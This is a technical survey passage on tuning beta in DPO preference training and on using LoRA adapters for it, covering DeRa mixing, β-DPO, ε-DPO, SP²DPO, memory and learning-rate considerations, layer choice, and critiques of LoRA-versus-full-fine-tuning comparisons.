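Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the reference model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained one. A value of 0.5 approximates training with twice the beta, and a value of 2 approximates training with half the beta. In the opening example, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ gives the better response a probability of 73%. Mixing with $\lambda = 2$ raises that to 88%, which is exactly the result for $\beta = 0.5$.

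The mixture is exact in that example because each response is a single choice. With longer responses it is only approximate, because mixing logits at each step doesn't account for how rewards vary among the possible continuations. Suppose the reference model begins with token A or token B with equal probability. A leads to one response with a reward of 0, while B leads to two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and −1. The optimal policy begins with B 61% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 79% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. Mixing the first-token logits with $\lambda = 2$ gives 70% instead of 79%.

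The derivation also assumes that the trained model is the optimal policy for its beta. A DPO model may have stopped short of the optimum or gone past it, and mixing then only scales the drift from the reference model that training produced. Kruzhilov's run at a beta of 0.0005 barely moved the model from the reference, so mixing had little drift to scale.

DeRa is therefore most useful for testing, without retraining, whether a model would benefit from more or less regularisation. It runs both models at every step of generation, which roughly doubles the computation, although some layer adapters allow a similar mixture inside a single model.

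### Setting beta for each batch or pair

Since the best beta depends on the data, several methods adjust it during training. Wu and colleagues' method, β-DPO, sets it for each batch. If $M$ is the implicit-reward gap of a pair, meaning a base value $\beta_0$ times the margin, then

$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is the average gap in the batch, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Batches that the model already separates well get a larger beta. The method also trains on only 80% of each batch, favouring pairs whose gap is close to the running average, because extreme gaps may indicate uninformative pairs or wrong labels.

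On Anthropic's dialogue data, β-DPO raised the win rate from 26.2% to 30.2% for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, from 42.8% to 48.7% at 1.4 billion, and from 51.5% to 57.1% at 2.8 billion. For the largest model, adjusting beta alone gave a win rate of 55.2%, and filtering alone gave 53.4%. At 1.4 billion parameters, adjusting beta without filtering added less than one percentage point.

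The gains on AlpacaEval 2 were smaller. The length-controlled win rate rose from 21.0% to 23.6% for a Mistral 7B model and from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama 3 8B, but Mistral's uncorrected win rate fell by about a point. Adding the same adjustment to SimPO gained about two points on each model. These gains are about as large as the two points Mistral-7B gained from a better fixed beta in the earlier sweep.

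Applying the same rule to each pair separately lowered the win rate. Wu and colleagues mixed dialogue pairs whose two responses differed greatly in quality into the original data. When such pairs made up 40% of the mixture, the win rate was 29.2% with a fixed beta, 34.9% with a beta for each batch and 16.8% with a beta for each pair. They attribute the lower win rate to outliers, which received extreme betas and then moved even further from the rest.

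Lee and colleagues nevertheless set beta for each pair in their method, ε-DPO, using small steps instead of a formula that can produce extreme values. For each pair, they use the DeRa approximation to estimate what the policy would look like if the current beta were slightly smaller, $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$, or slightly larger, $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$. They then compare how strongly each version favours the preferred response over the rejected one:

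- If this preference grows steadily as beta falls, the pair uses the smaller beta.
- If it grows steadily as beta rises, the pair uses the larger one.
- Otherwise, beta stays the same.

The average beta over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. The method needs no extra passes through either model, because DPO already computes both sets of logits.

The rule can be understood approximately by treating the mixture as exact for whole responses. The log-ratio between the preferred and the rejected response would then equal its value under the reference model plus $\lambda m$, so a smaller beta would always look better for pairs with a positive margin and worse for pairs with a negative one. As the model learned to rank most pairs correctly, beta would tend to fall during training. This is nearly the opposite of β-DPO, which raises beta when margins are above average.

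Even so, Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO outperforms β-DPO and most other variants of DPO on chat benchmarks, using UltraFeedback prompts and the same "instruct" set-up as the SimPO experiments. Part of its advantage may come from ending up at a smaller beta than the usual default. They also report that ε-DPO balances win rate and KL divergence better than TR-DPO, which keeps beta fixed and periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy.

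SP²DPO fixes a beta for each pair before training starts. He and colleagues had three language models grade all 59,960 pairs in their version of UltraFeedback, each with three different prompts. The graders estimated how large the difference between the two responses was and how confident they were that the label was right, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The product of the two scores sets beta:

$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{magnitude} \times \text{confidence}$$

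A clear safety violation might get a beta near 0.3, and a doubtful difference in style one near 0.03. Like β-DPO, SP²DPO gives a larger beta to pairs with a larger difference, but the larger beta can have the opposite effect. In β-DPO, a large gap means the model already separates the responses, so a larger beta can weaken the update. In SP²DPO, the difference comes from the graders' scores, which don't depend on the model. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so a larger beta then makes the update stronger.

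The baseline in these tests was DPO with a single beta tuned for each model, which is harder to beat than the usual default. SP²DPO improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for two of the four models, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters. It doesn't need a separate beta sweep for each model, but the full grading procedure takes nine judgements per pair, or about 540,000 for the dataset.

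## Setting up LoRA for preference training

LoRA leaves the DPO loss unchanged, but it affects where the reference probabilities come from, how much memory a run takes and which learning rate works. Every DPO step needs the log-probabilities of two responses under both the policy and the reference model. In full fine-tuning, these are two separate sets of weights. With LoRA, the frozen weights alone are the reference model, and the same weights plus the adapter are the policy. One training step on a pair then goes as follows:

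1. With the adapter on, the trainer runs both responses through the model and adds up their token log-probabilities. It keeps the intermediate values, known as activations, for step 4.
2. With the adapter off, it runs the same two responses through the frozen weights and keeps only the log-probabilities.
3. It computes the margin from these four numbers, multiplies it by beta and obtains the loss.
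4. It works backwards from the loss to find the gradients for the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$. The calculation passes through the frozen layers but produces no gradients for their weights.
5. The optimiser updates $A$ and $B$.

Because $B$ starts at zero, the two passes initially give identical results, and the first update changes only $B$.

Switching the adapter off saves memory but not computation, since the trainer still runs the model twice. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that LoRA also adds a little arithmetic to each pass. But LoRA can speed up training across several machines because the machines have fewer gradients to exchange.

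### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

The table is based on a common setup where the model computes with 16-bit numbers and the optimiser, AdamW, uses 32-bit numbers. The adapter has rank 16 and about 40 million parameters, and it covers every weight matrix in the layers of a model shaped like Llama 2 7B.

| Held in memory | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 16-bit | 14 GB | 14 GB |
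| Separate reference model, 16-bit | 14 GB | None |
| Trained weights, 32-bit | 28 GB | 0.16 GB |
| Gradients | 14 GB | 0.16 GB |
| AdamW's two running averages, 32-bit | 56 GB | 0.32 GB |
| Total before activations | 126 GB | 14.6 GB |

Most of the memory saving comes from the optimiser. Sharing the reference model saves only 14 GB, and full fine-tuning can save that too by computing and storing the reference log-probabilities before training.

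The 32-bit copy matters because preference training takes very small steps. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values in the usual 16-bit format are about 0.0001 apart, so an update of 0.0000005 is lost to rounding. For this reason, *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) kept 32-bit weights for full fine-tuning, while in its LoRA runs only the adapter was in 32 bits.

QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in about 4 bits each, would cut the 14 GB to roughly 3.5 GB. A user can also double the 14 GB to 28 GB by accident, because the trainer described in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* loads a model specified by name in 32 bits unless the user chooses a format.

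These totals exclude activations, which can take up even more memory. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-7B with four pairs at a time and sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Memory use peaked at 77 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB), although the adapter's gradients and AdamW averages took only 0.11 GiB. Ferrara and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a peak of 21.5 GB. They processed two pairs at a time, limited sequences to 1,280 tokens, stored the reference log-probabilities in advance and computed the scores over the vocabulary in pieces. The length and number of sequences can therefore determine whether a LoRA run fits on a given GPU.

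### When the reference includes an SFT adapter

Disabling the adapter gives the correct reference model only if the frozen weights are the SFT model. If the SFT stage also used LoRA, its updates are stored in an adapter, so disabling all adapters gives the pretrained model instead.

Suppose SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 20 nats and that of the rejected response by 15. If DPO mistakenly uses the pretrained model as the reference, the margin is already 5 nats before training begins. At $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's gradient weight then starts at 0.38 instead of 0.5, and the loss measures drift from the pretrained model instead of the SFT model.

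Hugging Face describes three main remedies. The first is to load two complete copies of the model, each with the SFT adapter, which works but wastes memory. The second is to merge the SFT adapter into the frozen weights and train a new adapter on top, so that switching off the new adapter gives the SFT model. The third is to load the SFT adapter twice under different names, train one copy and freeze the other, which needs extra memory for only one adapter.

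Storing the reference log-probabilities before training also avoids the problem, as long as the SFT adapter is enabled when the trainer computes them. Hugging Face's current trainer uses the model's state before DPO as the default reference, and users can pass in an existing adapter to continue training it.

### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

LoRA typically needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer*, a guide for users of the company's training service. A common mistake is to switch to LoRA and keep the old rate.

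The reason is that a step in $A$ and $B$ produces a smaller change in the weight matrix than a direct step of the same size. Let $G$ be the gradient for the whole matrix and $\eta$ the learning rate. Plain gradient descent changes the matrix by $-\eta G$ in full fine-tuning. For LoRA, He and colleagues derive the corresponding change, which with the outer scaling factor included is

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 \left( G A^\top A + B B^\top G \right)$$

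$B$ is zero at the start, so only the first term remains. The product $A^\top A$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in $r$ directions, and the small entries of $A$ shrink it further.

AdamW cancels the overall size of the gradient, but a gap remains. In full fine-tuning, its first step moves each weight by about $\eta$. In LoRA, it moves each entry of $B$ by about $\eta$, and this change reaches the weight matrix only after multiplication by $A$ and $\alpha/r$. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, a common initialisation gives the entries of $A$ a typical size of 0.009. With $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$, each weight then moves by roughly

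$$2 \times \sqrt{16} \times 0.009\,\eta \approx 0.07\,\eta$$

or about a fourteenth as far as in full fine-tuning. This is only a rough guide. After the first step $B$ grows and $A$ begins to change, and the estimate itself varies with the rank and $\alpha$.

The factor of ten comes from experiments. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* finds that the best learning rate for LoRA is also nearly independent of rank, because of the factor $1/r$. The adapter is a sum of $r$ components, and dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, whose expected size stays about the same as $r$ grows. However, *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that this depends on the combination of initialisation and scaling. With some combinations the best rate hardly changes with rank, and with others it falls in proportion to $1/r$.

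### Testing the tenfold rate with DPO

The BA-DPO paper, a September 2026 study of annotator bias, tests the tenfold rule directly on DPO. Ferrara and colleagues took responses from UltraFeedback, signed most of them with first names and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour names associated with women and with Black people. The SFT model gave each of these groups of names about half the probability. DPO pushed both figures close to 100%, an increase the researchers call amplification. Amplification measures how strongly the model picks up a known preference from the data, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the model's answers.

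They compared full fine-tuning with a rank-32 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using $\beta = 0.1$, 1,000 steps and one random seed.

| Training | Learning rate | Names associated with women | Names associated with Black people | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 49.8% | 51.7% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 96.4% | 99.2% | 0.037 nats |
| LoRA | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 95.2% | 98.8% | 0.038 nats |
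| LoRA | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.032 nats |

LoRA closely reproduced full fine-tuning when its learning rate was ten times the one used for full fine-tuning, but overshot at forty times. The odds of a name associated with women were about 27 to 1 after full fine-tuning, 20 to 1 with LoRA at ten times the rate, and 250 to 1 at forty times.

The higher rate also weakened the paper's own method, which adds a trainable term to the loss to absorb the annotators' bias. It removed 90% of the shift towards women's names under full fine-tuning, 93% under LoRA at the tenfold rate and 72% at the higher rate. Ferrara and colleagues explain that the policy learned the bias before the extra term could absorb it. The overshoot was not visible in the KL divergence, which was slightly lower at the higher rate, or in a reward model's score, which was slightly better.

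The experiment shows that LoRA can match full fine-tuning at ten times the learning rate, but it doesn't establish the best rate for either method. It tested only two rates for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and the model was small.

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* used the same tenfold ratio of learning rates in reinforcement learning. On SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, LoRA at $10^{-5}$ and full fine-tuning at $10^{-6}$ produced matching reward curves.

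### Tuned learning rates and LoRA variants

An untuned learning rate can also make one version of LoRA look better than another. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, tuning the rate for each.

PiSSA, one of the variants, starts $A$ and $B$ from the largest components of the pretrained weight matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. The table shows its accuracy on mathematics problems with Gemma-3-1B, at rank 128 and a batch size of 64.

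| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000063 | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA leads by five points at the lowest of these rates and trails by four at the highest, so testing only one of them would give a misleading comparison. When each method uses its best rate, the two differ by 0.2 points. Across models and tasks, the tuned methods usually finished within one or two points of each other.

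Lee and colleagues attribute the different best learning rates to the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA started with about ten times the curvature of plain LoRA, and its best learning rate was one-tenth of LoRA's.

He et al. tested 20 variants in more than 3,000 runs and likewise found that a well-tuned LoRA matches or beats most of them. Both studies used supervised tasks, so neither result is direct evidence about DPO. Plain LoRA with a tuned learning rate is still a reasonable default, but the rate needs retuning if the batch size changes. In the Gemma tests, the best rate rose from 0.0002 at a batch size of 16 to 0.0011 at 128.

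### Which layers to adapt

Most users put an adapter on every layer. Chen and colleagues tested whether the same number of trained parameters would be more effective in the middle layers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, using $\beta = 0.1$, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and three random seeds. They applied adapters only to the attention matrices.

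They first moved a block of adapted layers, about a third of the model's depth, from the bottom of each model to the top. The held-out DPO loss was lowest with the block near the middle. For Qwen, it fell from 0.692 with the lowest nine layers to 0.675 with layers 13 to 21, counting from zero. They then compared the middle third with two adapters that covered all layers. One had the same number of parameters as the middle third, at rank 5 or 6, and the other had rank 16.

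| Model | Adapter | Trained parameters | Held-out loss | Accuracy on held-out pairs | KL divergence on preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Middle layers, rank 16 | 3.2 million | 0.677 | 58.2% | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All layers, rank 5–6 | 3.2 million | 0.686 | 56.1% | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All layers, rank 16 | 10.1 million | 0.674 | 59.4% | 0.009 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Middle layers, rank 16 | 4.7 million | 0.663 | 59.4% | 0.020 |
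| Llama-3.1-8B | All layers, rank 5–6 | 4.7 million | 0.668 | 58.9% | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All layers, rank 16 | 13.6 million | 0.655 | 59.6% | 0.060 |

At equal parameter counts, adapting the middle layers gave a lower loss on both models, by more than the variation between seeds could explain. But none of these models had moved far from the starting loss of 0.693, and the largest average margin in the table's runs was about 1.5 nats. Because every adapter used the same learning rate, a lower loss may only mean that an adapter learned faster. Chen and colleagues also kept $\alpha/r$ at 2, so the thin adapter had a much smaller $\alpha$ in each layer and might have needed a higher learning rate.

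The judges did not confirm the ranking by loss. Two language models compared answers to 1,000 prompts, and three people compared answers to 120 prompts for each model. In the next table, a positive number means the adapter on the middle layers won more often, and an asterisk marks a 95% interval that excludes zero.

| Middle layers compared with | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
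| Qwen: all layers, same parameter count | +8.1 points* | +4.9 points | – |
| Qwen: all layers, rank 16 | −4.3 points | −2.9 points | −8.9 points |
| Llama: all layers, same parameter count | −7.6 points* | −8.3 points* | – |
| Llama: all layers, rank 16 | −6.1 points* | −7.7 points* | −6.9 points |

The last row uses layers 9 to 19, which the search by loss had selected, instead of the exact middle third. On Llama, both language-model judges preferred the thin all-layer adapter even though its loss was higher. On Qwen, only one of them clearly favoured the middle layers at equal size. The human votes are weak evidence because both of their intervals include zero and the annotators were the paper's three authors, who read Chinese translations of the answers. All the judged answers came from a single seed.

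Tests on other model sizes did not produce a simpler rule. On Qwen2.5-14B, a third language-model judge, Qwen3-Max, scored the middle-layer adapter 0.09 points higher than the thin adapter on a five-point scale, and the same as the rank-16 all-layer adapter. On the 3-billion-parameter model, adapting all layers at rank 16 gave a lower loss than adapting the middle ones, but the judge's scores again showed no clear difference.

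Chen and colleagues also switched off parts of the trained rank-16 all-layer adapter. On Llama, switching off the adapter's middle third clearly raised the held-out loss but had little effect on Qwen3-Max's scores. Switching off the lowest third had no clear effect on the loss but lowered the scores by 0.45 points. Held-out loss is therefore a poor basis for choosing layers if the aim is better answers.

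The practical advantage of adapting only the middle layers is lower memory use and faster training. On Qwen2.5-7B, peak memory was 60 GiB, compared with 77 GiB for the thin all-layer adapter, and each step took 19% less time. This is probably because the gradient calculation can stop at the lowest adapted layer, so the trainer needn't store activations for the layers below it. For users with enough memory, adapting all layers is the safer choice. Thinking Machines Lab also recommends adapting every weight matrix, because it found that attention-only adapters do worse even with the same number of parameters. The layer results might differ with adapters on every matrix.

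### Whether beta carries over from full fine-tuning

A beta tuned for full fine-tuning is a sensible starting value for LoRA, but only once the learning rate has been adjusted. Beta has the same role in the loss regardless of which parameters are trained. In the BA-DPO calibration, both methods used $\beta = 0.1$ and reached almost the same KL divergence once LoRA used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning.

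Changing beta can't make up for a learning rate that is too low, because AdamW cancels beta out of the early updates. Someone who keeps the full fine-tuning rate for LoRA and lowers beta to strengthen training would still get steps that are too small.

Adapters trained with the same beta and learning rate can also drift from the reference model by different amounts. In the Llama runs by Chen and colleagues, the KL divergence on preferred responses was three times as high with rank 16 in all layers as with rank 16 in the middle third. It is therefore worth measuring KL divergence again before reusing a beta with a different rank or set of adapted layers.

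Some researchers suggest that low rank itself limits drift from the reference model, which could make a KL penalty less necessary. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school mathematics for 300 steps with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. KL divergence grew with rank and was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. On Gemma-3-1B, a rank-16 adapter stayed about ten times closer to the reference than full fine-tuning did. Without a KL penalty, reward collapsed to zero under full fine-tuning but stayed just below 4 under LoRA, about the same as with the penalty.

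They support this with a proof that, for a simplified single-layer model, an upper bound on KL divergence rises with rank. But rank limits the directions in which a weight matrix can change, not the size of the change. Doubling $B$ doubles the change without affecting its rank.

The experiments also used fixed hyperparameters and one random seed. If full fine-tuning ran at the same learning rate as LoRA, LoRA could have drifted less only because it took smaller steps. When Ferrara and colleagues gave LoRA a learning rate ten times higher, its KL divergence was no lower than full fine-tuning's. However, their adapter had rank 32, which is a fairly loose restriction in a model whose residual stream has only 896 dimensions.

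## LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Published comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning have mixed results. In some, the two methods perform equally well, and in others LoRA scores a few points lower. Many also vary things other than which parameters are trained, and most do not use DPO.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, LoRA and full fine-tuning start from the same model and use the same data and beta, but the learning rate is tuned separately for each. Every run is repeated with several random seeds, and the evaluation includes judges' comparisons of the models' answers as well as the loss.

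Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, show how much the learning rate can matter. They trained models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. This was supervised training, so it isn't direct evidence about learning from preferences, but the design was unusually careful. They used 15 seeds per method and decided in advance to call the methods equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lay within two points of zero. The table gives the accuracy of their encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it.

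| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 82.6% | 84.6% | 2.06 points | 1.17 to 2.95 |
| Tuned for each method | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 points | −0.75 to 0.00 |

Full fine-tuning led LoRA by two points at conventional learning rates, but the two methods were equivalent once the rates were tuned. The conventional rates already followed the tenfold rule, at 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. The best rate for each method was a quarter of its conventional rate, so the ratio was still ten, but LoRA lost more accuracy when the rate was too high. At five times the conventional rate, its validation accuracy fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%. The learning rate therefore still has to be tuned, with the tenfold rule as a starting point.

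Seeds matter because two runs of the same method can differ by more than the methods do. In a simulation cited by Alderete and colleagues, comparisons with a single run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. They also cite a 2022 evaluation which found that earlier studies reporting parity had often picked the best checkpoint on the same examples they used for the final score. When the evaluation used separate examples for each step and 10 to 20 seeds, LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 points below full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

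Language-model judges also introduce noise. In the experiment on which layers to adapt, Chen and colleagues had two language-model judges and three people decide, for each prompt, whether one adapter won, the other won or they tied. The judges matched the people's majority verdict on 40% and 49% of prompts for Qwen, and on 58% and 66% for Llama. Random guessing would match on about a third.

### LoRA in reinforcement learning from preferences

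The broadest test with preference data comes from Google and predates most current practice. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on six datasets, for both models trained in RLHF, the reward model and the policy. It used PaLM 2 text models in three sizes for five of the datasets and Gemini Pro for the sixth, which contained questions about images. The adapters covered only the attention matrices and, in the text models, held less than 0.1% of the parameters.

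They trained the policies with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. All policies for a given dataset learned from the same reward model, so the reward model couldn't account for differences between them. A larger PaLM 2 model then judged the outputs. The table shows the results for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three sizes they trained.

| Task and measure | SFT model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
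|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to hostile prompts, share harmless | 75.5% | 98.2% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Helpful answers, win rate | 50% | 57.9% | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, win rate | 50% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Summaries of chat messages, win rate | 50% | 73.1% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Actions in Android apps, share correct | 77.7% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

Rank-16 LoRA finished within two points of full fine-tuning on three tasks and ahead of it on the other two. The lead on chat messages is small enough to be chance, because that dataset has only 500 test examples, which gives each win rate a standard error of about two points. LoRA compared less well with full fine-tuning on Gemini Pro. Full fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on image questions by 5.5 points over the SFT model, and the best adapter, at rank 32, raised it by 3.9.

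The paper's main text says that policies improve with rank, but the caption of its results table says that rank makes no significant difference. The results fit the main text better. Rank 16 beat rank 1 on four of the five text tasks, by 1.5 to 8.7 points, and on the Android task the rank-1 policy did no better than the SFT model. Reward models showed no such pattern. On Reddit summaries, a rank-4 reward model reached 79.7% accuracy, ahead of both full fine-tuning (78.7%) and rank 16 (77.0%).

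Sidahmed and colleagues also conclude that LoRA comes closer to full fine-tuning as models grow. For policies, most of the evidence for this is the smallest model's result on Reddit summaries, where the win rate was 31.7% with LoRA and 48.4% with full fine-tuning. On the other four tasks, the two methods differed by less than three points with that model. With the middle-sized model, LoRA was ahead on four of the five tasks, including the Android task, where it scored 69.4% and full fine-tuning scored 52.4%. Because LoRA is the more restricted method, a 17-point lead looks more like the result of a poor full fine-tuning run than a real advantage.

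The researchers tuned learning rates unevenly. For reward models, they searched for a rate for each method, and the best rate for LoRA was 10 times that of full fine-tuning on one dataset and 20 times on another. For the policies that summarised Reddit posts, they tried five rates but report only one final value, with no separate rate for LoRA. Their main comparison also uses the best of several LoRA ranks but only a single full fine-tuning result, which gives LoRA more chances to do well. They report no repeated seeds. The study is good evidence that LoRA gets most of the benefit of RLHF, but it can't settle differences of one or two points.

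LoRA saved more memory and time for reward models than for policies. LoRA reward models needed 43% to 74% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and trained 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. LoRA policies needed 74% to 80% of the memory and trained 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. Reinforcement learning also requires generating responses, scoring them and computing the reference model's probabilities, and LoRA does little to speed up these steps.

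An earlier experiment with PPO had a similar result. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained LLaMA 7B with rank-8 adapters on two GPUs instead of the eight that full fine-tuning required. Language models judged its answers against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The LoRA model won 47.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a fully fine-tuned model and 37.0% for the SFT model.

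However, Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware for full fine-tuning, so they downloaded a fully fine-tuned model that another group had released. That model had trained for the equivalent of 40 of their steps, compared with 100 for their LoRA model. The test had 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a lead of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. Changing LoRA's scaling constant $\alpha$ from 64 to the software's default of 1 had a much larger effect, lowering the LoRA model's win rate by about six points.

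Removing the KL penalty did not hurt Sun and colleagues' LoRA model, which had a 48.2% win rate without it. They had no full fine-tuning run without the penalty, so they could not check whether LoRA was the reason. Rottman and colleagues later saw a similar result in their GRPO experiments.

### Comparisons that used DPO

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to recognise whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the preferred response and the wrong label the rejected one. The accuracies below are each method's best on the development set.

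| Method | SFT only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.87% | 90.05% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.70% | 88.48% |

Full fine-tuning stayed ahead at both stages. The gap was larger at equal training length. After three passes through the data, full fine-tuning reached 89.2% and the best of three LoRA ranks reached 86.3%. The development set has about 40,000 examples, so the choice of test questions can't explain even the smaller gap of 1.6 points. But Feng and Yang ran each set-up only once, and they used the development set both to choose checkpoints and to report results.

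Learning rates are a more serious concern. In the three-pass SFT comparison, LoRA's learning rate was four times that of full fine-tuning, but the usual advice is ten times. For DPO, Feng and Yang tuned the learning rate and beta on the fully fine-tuned model and used the same values in all later DPO runs. LoRA therefore trained at 0.000005, a rate chosen for full fine-tuning, which normally needs a much smaller rate than LoRA. Even so, DPO added 0.8 points to the LoRA model and 0.2 to the fully fine-tuned model.

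The task also differs from ordinary preference training. A classifier with two labels computes a score for each. If $z_w$ is the score of the correct label and $z_l$ that of the wrong one, the supervised loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_w}}{e^{z_w} + e^{z_l}} = -\log\sigma(z_w - z_l)$$

The DPO loss in Feng and Yang's paper has no reference model, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is exactly $z_w - z_l$, so it becomes

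$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_w - z_l)\big)$$

At $\beta = 1$ the two losses are identical, and at the paper's value of 0.2 they differ only in how they scale the scores. (A reference model would subtract a fixed number from $z_w - z_l$ for each example.) This explains why DPO without SFT reached 89.5%, almost as high as SFT alone. Feng and Yang point out that the preferences here closely resemble the supervised labels. Their experiment is therefore mostly evidence about training a small classifier with LoRA, and provides little evidence about learning which of two written answers people prefer.

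LoRA brought no noticeable saving in time either, because GPT-2 is so small that computation, not memory, limited training on their GPU.

LoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning in the BA-DPO calibration. The calibration was closer to ordinary DPO, but it measured an artificial bias instead of the quality of answers.

For models with 7 billion parameters or more, the evidence is mostly indirect. Zephyr's developers used full fine-tuning and wrote that they expected similar results with LoRA, which they had not tried. Both versions of the model later appeared online. On one version's page, timlim123 asked in *Did the LoRa finetuned model end up performing the same* which was better, and noted that the LoRA version seemed to have the lower evaluation loss. A lower DPO loss does not necessarily mean better answers, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

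*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on Nvidia's training toolkit, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a larger model, Llama 2 70B. It reports comparable scores on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that a language model grades. The training method was SteerLM, which is closer to SFT than to DPO because it trains a model to imitate responses labelled with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. LoRA reduced the minimum number of GPUs from 32 to 8 and trained five times as fast on equal hardware. These gains were much larger than in Google's tests.

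Other papers used DPO with adapters but did not train the full model for comparison. One is *LoRTA* (2024), which introduces an adapter smaller than LoRA.

*LoRTA* reports a held-out loss of 0.44 for rank-1 LoRA on Llama 2 7B at a beta of 0.1, and its new adapter came close to that with under 1% as many trained parameters. Larger ranks brought no improvement. Also in 2024, researchers did more than 300 LoRA and QLoRA runs on Anthropic's dialogue data and BeaverTails, a set of safety judgements. DPO helped models that could already follow instructions but harmed some that had only been pretrained. None of those runs used full fine-tuning, so they don't show whether training every weight would have worked better.

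### Whether size, task or learning rate explains the disagreement

The table sets the main comparisons against the requirements for a fair one.

| Comparison | Kind of training | Largest model | Learning rate tuned for each method | Repeated seeds | Judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidahmed and colleagues | RLHF | PaLM 2 S and Gemini Pro | For reward models | None reported | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | RLHF | 7 billion parameters | No | Three, LoRA only | Yes |
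| Feng and Yang | SFT and DPO | 124 million | No | No | No, accuracy on labels |
| Alderete and colleagues | SFT | 400 million | Yes, for the encoder | Up to 15 | No, accuracy on labels |

Model size alone can't explain the disagreement. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on GPT-2 and on one task with Google's smallest model, which fits the idea that small models need more of their weights to change. But it matched full fine-tuning on the 400-million-parameter encoder once each method's learning rate was tuned.

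The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning probably depends partly on the task. Alderete and colleagues also trained a decoder, a model that generates text, at the conventional learning rates. When it had to write only a verdict, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.7 points. When it also had to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict, LoRA gained 4.0 points and full fine-tuning gained 1.3, so the two scored the same. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help, so LoRA seems to have needed a more informative target rather than a longer one. Preference pairs made of whole responses may provide such a target, unlike the labels in Feng and Yang's experiment, but nobody has tested this with DPO.

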